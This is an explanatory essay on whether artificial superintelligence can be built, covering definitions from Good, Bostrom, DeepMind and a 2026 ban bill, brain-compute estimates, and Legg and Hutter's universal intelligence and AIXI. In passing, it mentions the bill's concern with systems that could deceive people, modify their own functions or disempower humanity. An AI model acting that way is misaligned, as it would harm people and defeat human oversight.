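# Artificial superintelligence: what it would be, whether it can be built, and what human intelligence shows about it

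## What superintelligence means and what the human case is used to show

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical machine intelligence far above the human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI companies disagree about whether anyone can build it. Much of the disagreement is about what human intelligence shows. Humans are the only clear example of high general intelligence, and evolution produced them. Some writers conclude from this that machines of equal or greater intelligence must be possible, while others conclude that such machines may never be built.

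### Narrow systems, AGI and ASI

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the usual three levels of AI. A narrow system performs one function at human level or better but cannot adapt to new goals. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a standard example. AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, is another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts both as superhuman and adds that computers have long outperformed people at arithmetic. By that standard even a pocket calculator is superhuman, so the important part of the definition of ASI is "nearly all".

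Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that roughly matches one person across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed example, but a hypothetical one is a single program that could do a small firm's accounts, work on a contract dispute and learn an unfamiliar language, each about as well as an ordinary employee. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the level at the median human. They also write that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. The first AGI would therefore be far better than people at many tasks by the time it reached the median on the rest. Researchers call such an uneven pattern of abilities a jagged profile.

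The same authors compare ASI with an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who work on one problem for ten years. The group is roughly equivalent to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably outperform it, in perhaps a tenth of the time, on virtually any problem that people care about. AlphaGo fails this test however well it plays, because it only plays the board game Go. Other authors use a much lower standard.

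All of these terms concern performance. Whether a machine that performed like this would be conscious is a separate question. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that even a machine that emulated a human brain need not have a mind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets this objection aside by treating intelligence, for his purposes, as a matter of behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. He points out that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) also treated consciousness as a separate question, and its median estimate of the probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle was 90%. Neither that figure nor doubts about machine consciousness are evidence about how capable machines can become.

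### A common sceptical argument

An explainer on ASI from the technology company IBM, by Mucci and Stryker (2023), reports a common doubt in two sentences. Human intelligence is the product of specific evolutionary factors and may not be an optimal or universal form of intelligence; and the brain is still not fully understood, which makes it difficult to recreate. They name no one who holds this view, and they stop at "difficult". Sceptics often want something stronger, and then the argument runs:

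1. Human intelligence came from particular evolutionary circumstances, so it may be neither optimal nor universal.
2. People only partly understand how the brain works.
3. Therefore machines may never equal human intelligence, let alone surpass it.

The "may" in the conclusion could mean only that nobody can rule out failure, which almost anyone would accept without the premises. It could also mean, more interestingly, that the premises give a reason to expect failure, but then the conclusion does not follow from them.

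If human intelligence is not the best possible, something better is possible, at least in principle, and there are decent reasons to believe that it is not the best. *What is superintelligence?* (Snyder-Beattie and Dewey, 2014) observes that natural selection favoured brains for reproductive success rather than cleverness, and that a brain has to fit through the birth canal, a limit that does not apply to data centres. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that people do science only by repurposing a reasoning ability that evolved for survival, and quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Bostrom thinks humans filled that niche because they got there first. This is a plausible guess, but there is no second known technological species to check it against.

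Even if systems more intelligent than humans are possible, we may not be able to reach them. Chalmers notes that humans might be at a local maximum, where better designs exist but no easy path leads to them from systems like us. He finds this implausible but doesn't claim to refute it. A sceptic who wanted to rely on this possibility would have to argue for it separately.

Universality works in a similar way. If human intelligence is one specialised form among several, a machine might do as well with another form and would not need to copy people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) starts from this premise, describing human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities shaped by selective pressures. It concludes that the most capable machines need not be good at the same things as people, which does not mean that they must fail.

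A subtler sceptical argument is that if no universal scale of intelligence exists, "surpass" may have no clear meaning. To address this, Chalmers rebuilds his own argument without a general notion of intelligence, comparing particular capacities instead, such as programming ability or a specific kind of reasoning. That seems to me the right repair, because a machine that beat people at every capacity anyone cared to name would have surpassed them even if no universal scale existed.

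The incomplete understanding of the brain matters only if copying the brain is necessary. Mucci and Stryker themselves call replicating the human mind "one potential pathway". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that many existing superhuman systems appear to use methods that differ substantially from human ones. Building something also doesn't always require a theory of it. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page by advocates at If Anyone Builds It who argue that superhuman AI is feasible, gives two examples. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Today's AI developers rely on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors and works even though the developers have no theory of intelligence.

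Those examples show that understanding is not always needed, but not that a blind search will reach general intelligence in a reasonable time. The clearest successes of methods unlike human thinking, such as Deep Blue and AlphaFold, are also narrow. So the reply removes the sceptic's reason for expecting failure but gives only a weak reason to expect success.

The argument needs a further premise to work. A sceptic could add that only a copy of the brain could match the brain, and that people will never understand it well enough to make one. Or the sceptic could claim that evolution needed so intricate a history, or so much luck, that no engineer could find a substitute; Chalmers lists both among the ways to resist his own case. A third option is to hold that, whatever the physical limits on intelligence, the limit on what people can create happens to fall at their own level. Each of these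 claims is substantial and needs its own evidence. The one claim a sceptic cannot comfortably add is that human intelligence is already the best possible, because that would mean giving up the premise the argument began with.

### Four uses of the human case

The argument looks stronger than it is, partly because "human intelligence" serves several purposes in it and in the wider debate, and a fact that matters for one purpose may be irrelevant to another.

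People can serve as a **measure**. The definitions of AGI and ASI above use them this way, with ASI being whatever exceeds a chosen human level by enough. It is debatable whether that level should be that of an average person, the best person, or a whole research field, but choosing a level provides no evidence about whether anything can exceed it.

Human intelligence can also serve as a **proof of possibility**. If physical processes produced it, then physical processes can produce intelligence of that level. The argument from evolution rests on this inference, which assumes that nothing non-physical contributed to human intelligence. Chalmers, who has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, still judges that the weight of evidence favours a mechanical brain. Strictly, though, the proof shows only that human-level intelligence is possible. Similarly, a species that can run at 40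 kilometres an hour shows that legs can reach that speed, but not whether they can reach 80. The case for ASI therefore always needs a second step, from the human level to something above it.

A third use treats the brain as a **design to copy**. Brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain's internal workings in a computer, is the purest form, while artificial neural networks borrow much more loosely. Gaps in neuroscience do matter for this use. A successful copy would show that a machine can match a person, but a failed one would show only that this route is hard. Even success would not explain how to exceed human intelligence, since, as Chalmers points out, improving an emulation past a certain accuracy makes it more faithful to the brain, not more intelligent. Faster hardware or deliberate changes to the emulated brain might take it further, but the design would then no longer come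 entirely from the brain.

Lastly, some writers treat human intelligence as a possible **ceiling**. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* describes natural intelligence as capped by hard limits and human intelligence as the product of an extraordinarily rare evolutionary event. But a rare event can produce something mediocre, so rarity doesn't show that human intelligence is the maximum. An opinion piece from the University of Otago reasons more cautiously from the limits of computation: some problems are impossible to solve, others are impossible to solve efficiently, and nothing travels faster than light, so intelligence quite possibly has limits too. It draws a comparison with a falling skydiver, who stops accelerating at terminal velocity. The comparison is apt, but terminal velocity depends on the shape and weight of the falling object, and a limit on intelligence likewise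 need not be at the human level. Genewein and colleagues accept that any intelligent system has fundamental limits but still think a plateau at or near the human level is unlikely, at least for collectives of machines.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and a sceptic about superhuman AI, runs into the same difficulty. On his site The Technium, he lists assumptions that he thinks forecasts of superhuman AI rely on without evidence. They include the claims that AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours, that people can make human intelligence in silicon, and that intelligence can expand without limit. ASI in the sense used here doesn't require the last assumption. It requires that intelligence can go well beyond the human level, which could be true even if intelligence has a limit.

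### Three senses of "achievable"

Kelly uses his list to dispute the claim that superhuman intelligence will arise *soon*. Other sceptics claim that it cannot arise at all. A third claim, between these two, is about cost.

The weakest sense is **possible in principle**, meaning that no law of physics or logic forbids it. Snyder-Beattie and Dewey quote the physicist Stephen Hawking and co-authors, who wrote that no physical law prevents matter from performing more advanced computations than human brains do. This sense is so permissive that it includes a giant look-up table with a stored answer to every question anyone might ask, although no one could ever build the memory to hold it.

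Another sense of "possible" is **possible with feasible resources**, which takes numbers to judge. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of numbers in the format that computers use for scientific work. A count of FLOP is a total amount of computation, like the distance of a journey. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is a rate, like speed. *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* criticizes writers' use of "FLOPs" for both.

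*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives figures that show how much more computation it can take to train a system than to run it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify one picture, but its training took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a billion times more. The V100, a chip that cost roughly $10,000 at the time, can perform about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. At full speed it would classify the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second and complete the training in about 28 hours.

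Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance, and puts less than a 10% chance on a requirement above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Dividing the training run's total of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP by the brain's rate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s gives a time, not a number of brains. The result is 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours of one brain's work.

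On these estimates, ten V100s have enough raw arithmetic speed to match a person, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer at about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, has hundreds of times that much. Carlsmith cautions against relying heavily on the numbers. He consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus, and he left out memory and data movement, which are often the bottleneck. He also estimated how much computing power would be enough, not the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task may differ from the brain's. Most importantly, the estimates assume the right software, which may be very hard to create. They also cover only matching a person, and an ASI might or might not need far more.

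The most demanding sense is **likely soon**, and Carlsmith says explicitly that his estimates do not imply it. Forecasters have a poor record of dating advances in AI. I. J. Good, the statistician who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person, expected one by 2000. Chalmers, who collects several such dates, allowed "centuries" for human-level AI in his own argument. In 2010 he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. A missed date counts against the forecaster's method, but it has no bearing on whether such a machine is possible in principle and little on what it would cost to build.

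Sceptics who argue from evolution and the brain mix up these senses. People only partly understand the brain today, which is a fair reason to expect delay on any approach that relies on copying it. But to support the claim that superintelligence can never be built, a sceptic would have to show either that something makes it impossible or that it will stay too expensive however long people work on it.

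## Definitions that compare machines with people

Whether ASI can be built depends on the definition, and the definitions in use differ widely. Most compare machines with people, so applying one requires knowing which people the machine must beat, at which tasks and by how much. Changing one or two words on any of these points can change whether an existing system qualifies.

### The cleverest person

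The usual starting point is the "ultraintelligent machine", which I. J. Good defined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good compared the machine with individuals, but because it has to beat any person at every intellectual activity, it has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation, which no human being could do. Good did not say how large a margin "far" meant.

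Good's definition covers all intellectual activities because designing machines is one of them. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. But this argument requires only skill at designing machines. A system that was far better than people at designing AI but mediocre at poetry could start the same process without meeting Good's definition.

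Good also accepted one of the sceptic's premises, that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He treated this as a task to start on, and much of his paper is a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) similarly defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Unlike Good's definition, this one allows a few exceptions. It also refers to an "intellect" rather than a "machine", so cultured brain tissue could qualify as well as a computer or a network of computers. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields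 they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom loosened the definition by replacing "the best human brains" with "humans", describing an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every domain of interest. The new wording leaves open whether it would be enough for a system to greatly exceed the average person at mathematics if it were still worse than a working mathematician.

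### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The same book describes three forms that a superintelligence could take.

A **speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would do a year of thinking in under nine hours. It would gain most on work that consists only of thought, such as proving a theorem, and least on work that has to wait for physical processes, such as the growth of bacteria in a dish.

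A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. The word "current" excludes today's companies and universities. Organisations do best on problems that people can split into parts, such as engineering an aircraft. Pooling the efforts of a thousand mediocre composers wouldn't produce a great symphony. Bostrom had ruled out companies in 1998, but with this category he allowed that a much more capable kind of organisation could qualify.

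A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. The idea is modeled on the difference between people and other animals. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still not learn algebra. This form is the hardest to describe, because people would have to describe kinds of thought they aren't capable of.

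Bostrom (1998) had already mentioned a distinction between weak and strong superintelligence in *FAQ*. "Weak" usually means a human-level mind that runs faster, and "strong" means a mind that is also better in quality.

Human intelligence is much better evidence for speed and collective superintelligence than for quality superintelligence. Existing brains show that minds of human quality are possible. A speed superintelligence would be a faster version of such a mind, and a collective one could be a great many of them in a better organisation. A quality superintelligence has no precedent. However, Bostrom argued that any of the three could, given time, develop the technology to build the other two. If he is right, anyone who doubts that a mind could be qualitatively better than ours would have to explain why faster or more numerous human-quality minds could not build one.

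### A field of experts with the technology of 2010

The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* sets a much higher standard than Good or Bostrom did. Its ASI has to outperform imagined groups of tens of thousands of experts on virtually all tasks, taking about one year for work that takes the experts ten. The definition also limits the experts to the technology and cultural products, such as textbooks, available in 2010.

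If the group has 20,000 members, its ten years of work come to 200,000 person-years, or about 5,000 forty-year careers. To meet Good's definition, a machine would only have to outdo one person at a time.

Genewein and colleagues judge a human group by the best result that people recruited from the whole population could achieve, whether through a team of the ideal size or one outstanding member. A machine therefore cannot outperform the group merely because large committees work inefficiently. Likewise, a single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They concede that a system at expert level, but no higher, in every field would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, since no person is an expert in everything, though they reserve the term ASI for more capable systems.

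The definition includes a date because tools make people more capable. A chemist with simulation software can solve problems that the same chemist could not solve with pencil and paper, so a standard based on what people can do rises with each new tool. Without a date, no machine could ever surpass people, because in the extreme case they could build an ASI and use it to pass any test.

Fixing the technology at 2010 prevents this. The imaginary experts have computers and the internet but no modern AI, because 2010 was shortly before AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the current wave of AI. They could still invent things during their ten years, but Genewein and colleagues judge that this would not be enough to build an ASI and then use it. This judgment has some historical support, since real AI researchers did not build one between 2010 and 2020.

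They also considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. This definition needs no date, because the people always have the newest tool, the machine itself. But it could be much harder to meet. People might go on adding something useful long after the machine had surpassed every human field on its own, and it would not qualify until they stopped. In chess, for example, a person working with a program could do better than a program alone for some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

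Genewein and colleagues give another reason for setting this definition aside, which is that it wrongly suggests people would be obsolete. They argue that even if people could add nothing to an ASI's cognitive work, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

### A petition and a bill

Outside research, definitions of superintelligence have to work in short public statements or in laws that courts can enforce. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

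The call itself doesn't define the word, but a paragraph of context above the signatures describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" most naturally means each person taken individually, which is close to Good's standard. It could also mean all of humanity working together, which would be a higher standard than even DeepMind's.

The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that organised the statement, used a weaker definition when announcing it. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". This replaces "essentially all" with "most" and drops "significantly". A system that narrowly beat the best people at 60% of tasks would meet this definition but clearly fail the one in the statement.

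US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's text defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate ran as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, words the first definition as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

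That wording sets no margin, so a system that exceeded people only slightly would qualify. It also leaves unclear whether "human cognitive performance" means that of an average adult, a professional or the best person alive. "Most" is hard to apply without an agreed list of domains, because the result depends on whether mathematics, for example, counts as one domain or many.

The sponsors' summary of the bill gives an even looser definition. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar count any system as a superintelligence if it can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Under that wording, every AGI would be a superintelligence. A 2025 Senate bill with similar wording would set up a programme to assess systems that might match or exceed human cognition across most domains, according to Legisletter's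 *S. 2938*.

The danger test, by contrast, doesn't compare machines with people. A system could meet it despite being bad at chess and poetry, while one far better than people at everything could fail to meet it if it had no means of acting on the world. Legislators who want to prevent a catastrophe have good reason to include such a test, but the bill uses the same term for this hazard and for a level of intelligence.

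Some politicians use the word without any threshold of ability. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that American government documents would replace "artificial" with "super", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That usage would apply "super intelligence" to every AI system, including a spam filter.

### Four cases

The table below applies the definitions to AlphaGo, the Go program; a large present-day corporation; one able person's mind, copied into a computer and run a thousand times faster than a brain; and GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading AI models of late 2026. None of the definitions comes with a test, so the verdicts are interpretations of their wording. For the bill, the table uses only the comparison with people.

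| Definition | AlphaGo | Large corporation | Human mind at 1,000 times speed | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No: one activity | No: not a machine | Only if speed alone counts as surpassing | No: must far surpass people at everything |
| Bostrom, 1998 | No: one field | No: not an intellect | Doubtful: faster, but not clearly smarter | No: too uneven |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No: one domain | No: a collective would have to be far more capable | Yes: a speed superintelligence | No: too uneven |
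| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | No: one domain | No: roughly the thing to beat | Probably not: too little labour | No: not yet general enough |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | No: one task | No: not AI | Only if speed alone counts as outperforming | No: "essentially all" tasks |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | No: one domain | No: not AI | Probably, if a copied mind counts as AI | Arguable |

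AlphaGo and the corporation meet none of the definitions. Good's definition excludes the corporation because it is not a machine, while DeepMind's excludes it because it does not perform well enough. If a company could outperform whole research fields at everything, Good's definition would still exclude it, and whether it met DeepMind's would depend on how much of the work machines did.

The definitions differ most on the fast mind. It is clearly a superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 scheme, but under Good's definition the answer depends on whether doing the same things sooner counts as surpassing someone. The fast mind would easily beat a person at writing a sound legal opinion by tomorrow, but its speed wouldn't help it find a proof that the same mind at normal speed could never have found in any amount of time.

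DeepMind's threshold is harder for the fast mind to meet. In one year the mind does 1,000 years' worth of thinking, which is half of one per cent of the 200,000 person-years that the 20,000 experts put in. To match their labour in a year, it would have to run 200,000 times faster than a brain. The comparison is rough, because a single mind spends no time in meetings and can follow a long chain of reasoning that a group would have to divide up. But it starts with one person's knowledge and talents, and some of the experts would have talents it lacks.

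The verdicts on GPT-6 Astra depend on evidence about its abilities, which are a good example of a jagged profile. In September 2026 it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the best systems. Hardly anyone could match that performance across so many branches of mathematics.

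The same model did much worse on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and all of which people solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model scored 62.7% with its Standard harness, the software that shows a model the environment, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers. The model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which uses memory-management features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair basis for comparing models.

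Someone who counts the harness as part of the system could therefore say that this weakness has gone. But the score wouldn't show superintelligence by Good's standard or Bostrom's, because on a test where people solve everything, a machine can at best match them. FrontierMath has a similar limit, because its writers already know the answers.

Work with no maximum score shows more about the margin. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. In another run, AI translated a program of about 500,000 lines between programming languages in under two weeks. If the fluid-flow proof holds up, AI has settled a kind of question that specialists had worked on for far longer than ten years. That would be a striking result on one problem by DeepMind's standard, but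 the standard covers virtually all problems.

Only the bill's definition leaves much room for argument about whether today's models meet it. If "human" means an ordinary adult and "domains" means school and university subjects, a good lawyer could argue that GPT-6 Astra already exceeds human performance in most of them. The argument is much weaker if "human" means the best specialists, or if "domains" includes running a business for a year and comforting a frightened child. A separate part of the bill only pauses work on "advanced AI", so the sponsors evidently don't think they are banning today's models, but the definition alone doesn't make that clear.

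### Whether the human baseline moves

One objection to all these definitions is that human ability isn't fixed. When Good wrote of "any man however clever", people had no pocket calculators or language models. If the comparison is with people and whatever tools they have, a superintelligent machine could stop qualifying a year later because people had better tools, even if the machine hadn't changed. A mediocre machine could also come to count as superintelligent without changing, if people relied on machines so heavily that they forgot how to reason for themselves.

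DeepMind's fixed date resolves both worries, and Bostrom's 1998 wording does so more simply, because a comparison with "the best human brains" leaves out the tools. With either approach, though, calling a system superintelligent could mislead people about how they compare with it. A system could outperform every research group of 2010, and so meet the definition, but still be worse than the groups of 2026, which have AI of their own.

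DeepMind's version also gives the machine an advantage that the date doesn't remove. The experts have only what was known in 2010 and what they can add to it in ten years, but the machine may have learned from everything published since. If asked for a protein structure that biologists worked out in 2022, the machine might beat the experts by remembering the answer. A fair comparison would have to use problems that nobody has solved, or a machine trained only on older material.

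The objection matters less to whether ASI can be built. A moving baseline affects when a machine counts as superintelligent, but not what anyone can build. Any fixed baseline, even an arbitrary one, lets us ask whether machines can go far beyond it. Some critics argue that human intelligence is too specialised to be a yardstick for general intelligence. This is a deeper difficulty, and fixing the baseline at a particular date does not resolve it.

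### Whether anyone could check "virtually all tasks"

The other common objection is that the definition is hard to test. Nobody can list all cognitive tasks, and a test can include only a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Developers train their systems to do well on well-known tests, so success on those tests may not carry over to other tasks. DeepMind's comparison group, 20,000 experts sent back to 2010 for a decade, is also impossible to assemble. A critic could conclude that the definition has no practical meaning.

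That goes too far, because it is much easier to show that a system fails the definition than to show that it meets it. A broad and persistent weakness is enough to show that a system is not superhuman at virtually everything. A single failure is not enough, since "virtually" allows exceptions, and how many it allows is a matter of judgement. So people can say with some confidence that AlphaGo fails the definition, and with reasonable confidence that present models do, even though they might argue for years about a system with no obvious weaknesses.

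Past research can also replace the imaginary experts in the comparison. From 2010 to 2020, large numbers of researchers worked on particular problems in medicine, physics and mathematics, and many of those problems remained unsolved. If a system solved a wide selection of those unsolved problems within a year, that would be good evidence that it met DeepMind's threshold in those fields. Someone would have to choose the problems in advance so that failures were counted as well as successes. Checking the answers can be straightforward in mathematics, because a program can verify each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. There is no such check for a new economic policy or a theory of history, and experts might be unable to tell a superhuman answer from a persuasive wrong one.

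Genewein and colleagues avoid much of the problem by not drawing an exact line. They treat intelligence as a continuum, modeled on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which averages an agent's success over all computable environments. They ask how machines might get from AGI to ASI, and for that purpose ASI only has to be much further along the continuum than AGI.

Sanders and Casar's bill needs a clear definition because it threatens people with up to 20 years in prison. It partly makes up for its vague one with more specific triggers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan reports that the pause on advanced AI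 applies to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more. A developer's records could show whether a system had reached that threshold, but it measures only the computation used in training and doesn't compare the system with people.

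## Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence without a human yardstick

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who both later worked at Google DeepMind, tried to define intelligence without reference to people. Such a definition avoids arguments about which people a machine must beat. Legg and Hutter pointed out that an IQ score only ranks a person against some larger group. That is little use for machines, which might be far better than the whole group, so they wanted an absolute scale.

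Legg and Hutter surveyed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure, universal intelligence, expresses each part of that statement mathematically.

### From a sentence to a formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, while either other guess wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change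 the guess. How the player works inside makes no difference, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

The reward represents the goal, just as a trainer who cannot explain a trick to a dog can still reward the dog for doing it. But which agent earns the most total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by considering only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's value in an environment, written V, is its expected total reward there.

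Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. As far as anyone knows, this includes the physical universe. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

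They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will do. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2<sup>−K</sup>. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then the weighted sum of its values over the set E of all these environments μ:

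Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

A toy case with only three environments shows how the sum works. The complexities are unrealistically small, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

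Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.031 + 0.002, or about 0.258. Agent B scores 0.125 + 0.056 + 0.014, or about 0.195. B does better in two of the three environments, but A has the higher total because it does better in the simplest one, which has the most weight.

For the same reason, Deep Blue would score very low. Chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns in any other environment. Legg and Hutter argue that a basic program that records which actions earned rewards and usually repeats the best one would outscore it.

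*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight in the definition. Some environments must count for more than others because the sum is infinite, but making the simple ones count most is a choice about what intelligence should mean.

### AIXI, the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described in 2000. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen so far and weights each by its simplicity. It then works out the rewards that would follow from every possible course of action and takes the action with the highest expected total. As Genewein and colleagues explain, a specialist could beat AIXI in a particular environment, but no agent has a higher weighted average.

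Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute K. Finding a program that produces a given string is easy, but proving that it is the shortest means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually stop. Even with the values of K, calculating the expected rewards would take far too much computation to be practical.

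This matters less than one might expect for what is possible. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that computable agents can score as close to AIXI as anyone likes. Their version of the measure gives later rewards less weight. An agent could therefore store AIXI's responses for a long enough opening period in a table, and whatever it did afterwards would hardly affect its score.

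So unless people already have the maximum score, some possible program would score higher. But such a program is "possible in principle" only in a sense broad enough to include giant look-up tables, and the proof gives no method for filling one in.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

A task that takes one line in one programming language may take several pages in another, so Kolmogorov complexity must be defined relative to a reference machine, a particular universal computer that runs the programs. Any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing the machine can raise the complexity by no more than the interpreter's length. Legg and Hutter took this as evidence that the choice of machine makes little difference to K.

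The choice of reference machine can greatly change the intelligence score. Suppose another reference machine reverses the complexities in the table, so that environment 1 takes 6 bits and environment 3 takes 2. Agent A's score falls to about 0.070 and agent B's rises to about 0.289, which reverses their ranking although neither agent has changed. No complexity changes by more than four bits, but four bits change a weight by a factor of 16. An interpreter of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, could change a weight by a factor of more than 10<sup>30</sup>.

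A bad choice of machine does limited harm to a system that only makes predictions, because the system makes some extra mistakes, detects them and recovers. But an agent that acts might never find out that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter showed this with what they call a dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to environments before it has seen anything.

Leike and Hutter take any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", and choose a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world with a trap. The world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. An AIXI built on this machine starts out with a strong belief in the trap. While it follows the rule, a world with the trap looks the same as one without it, so nothing it observes weakens the belief. It can test the belief only by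 breaking the rule, which seems too dangerous unless following the rule yields almost no reward. In a game of predicting binary digits, such an AIXI could keep to a rule that is right a third of the time, even though random guessing would be right half the time.

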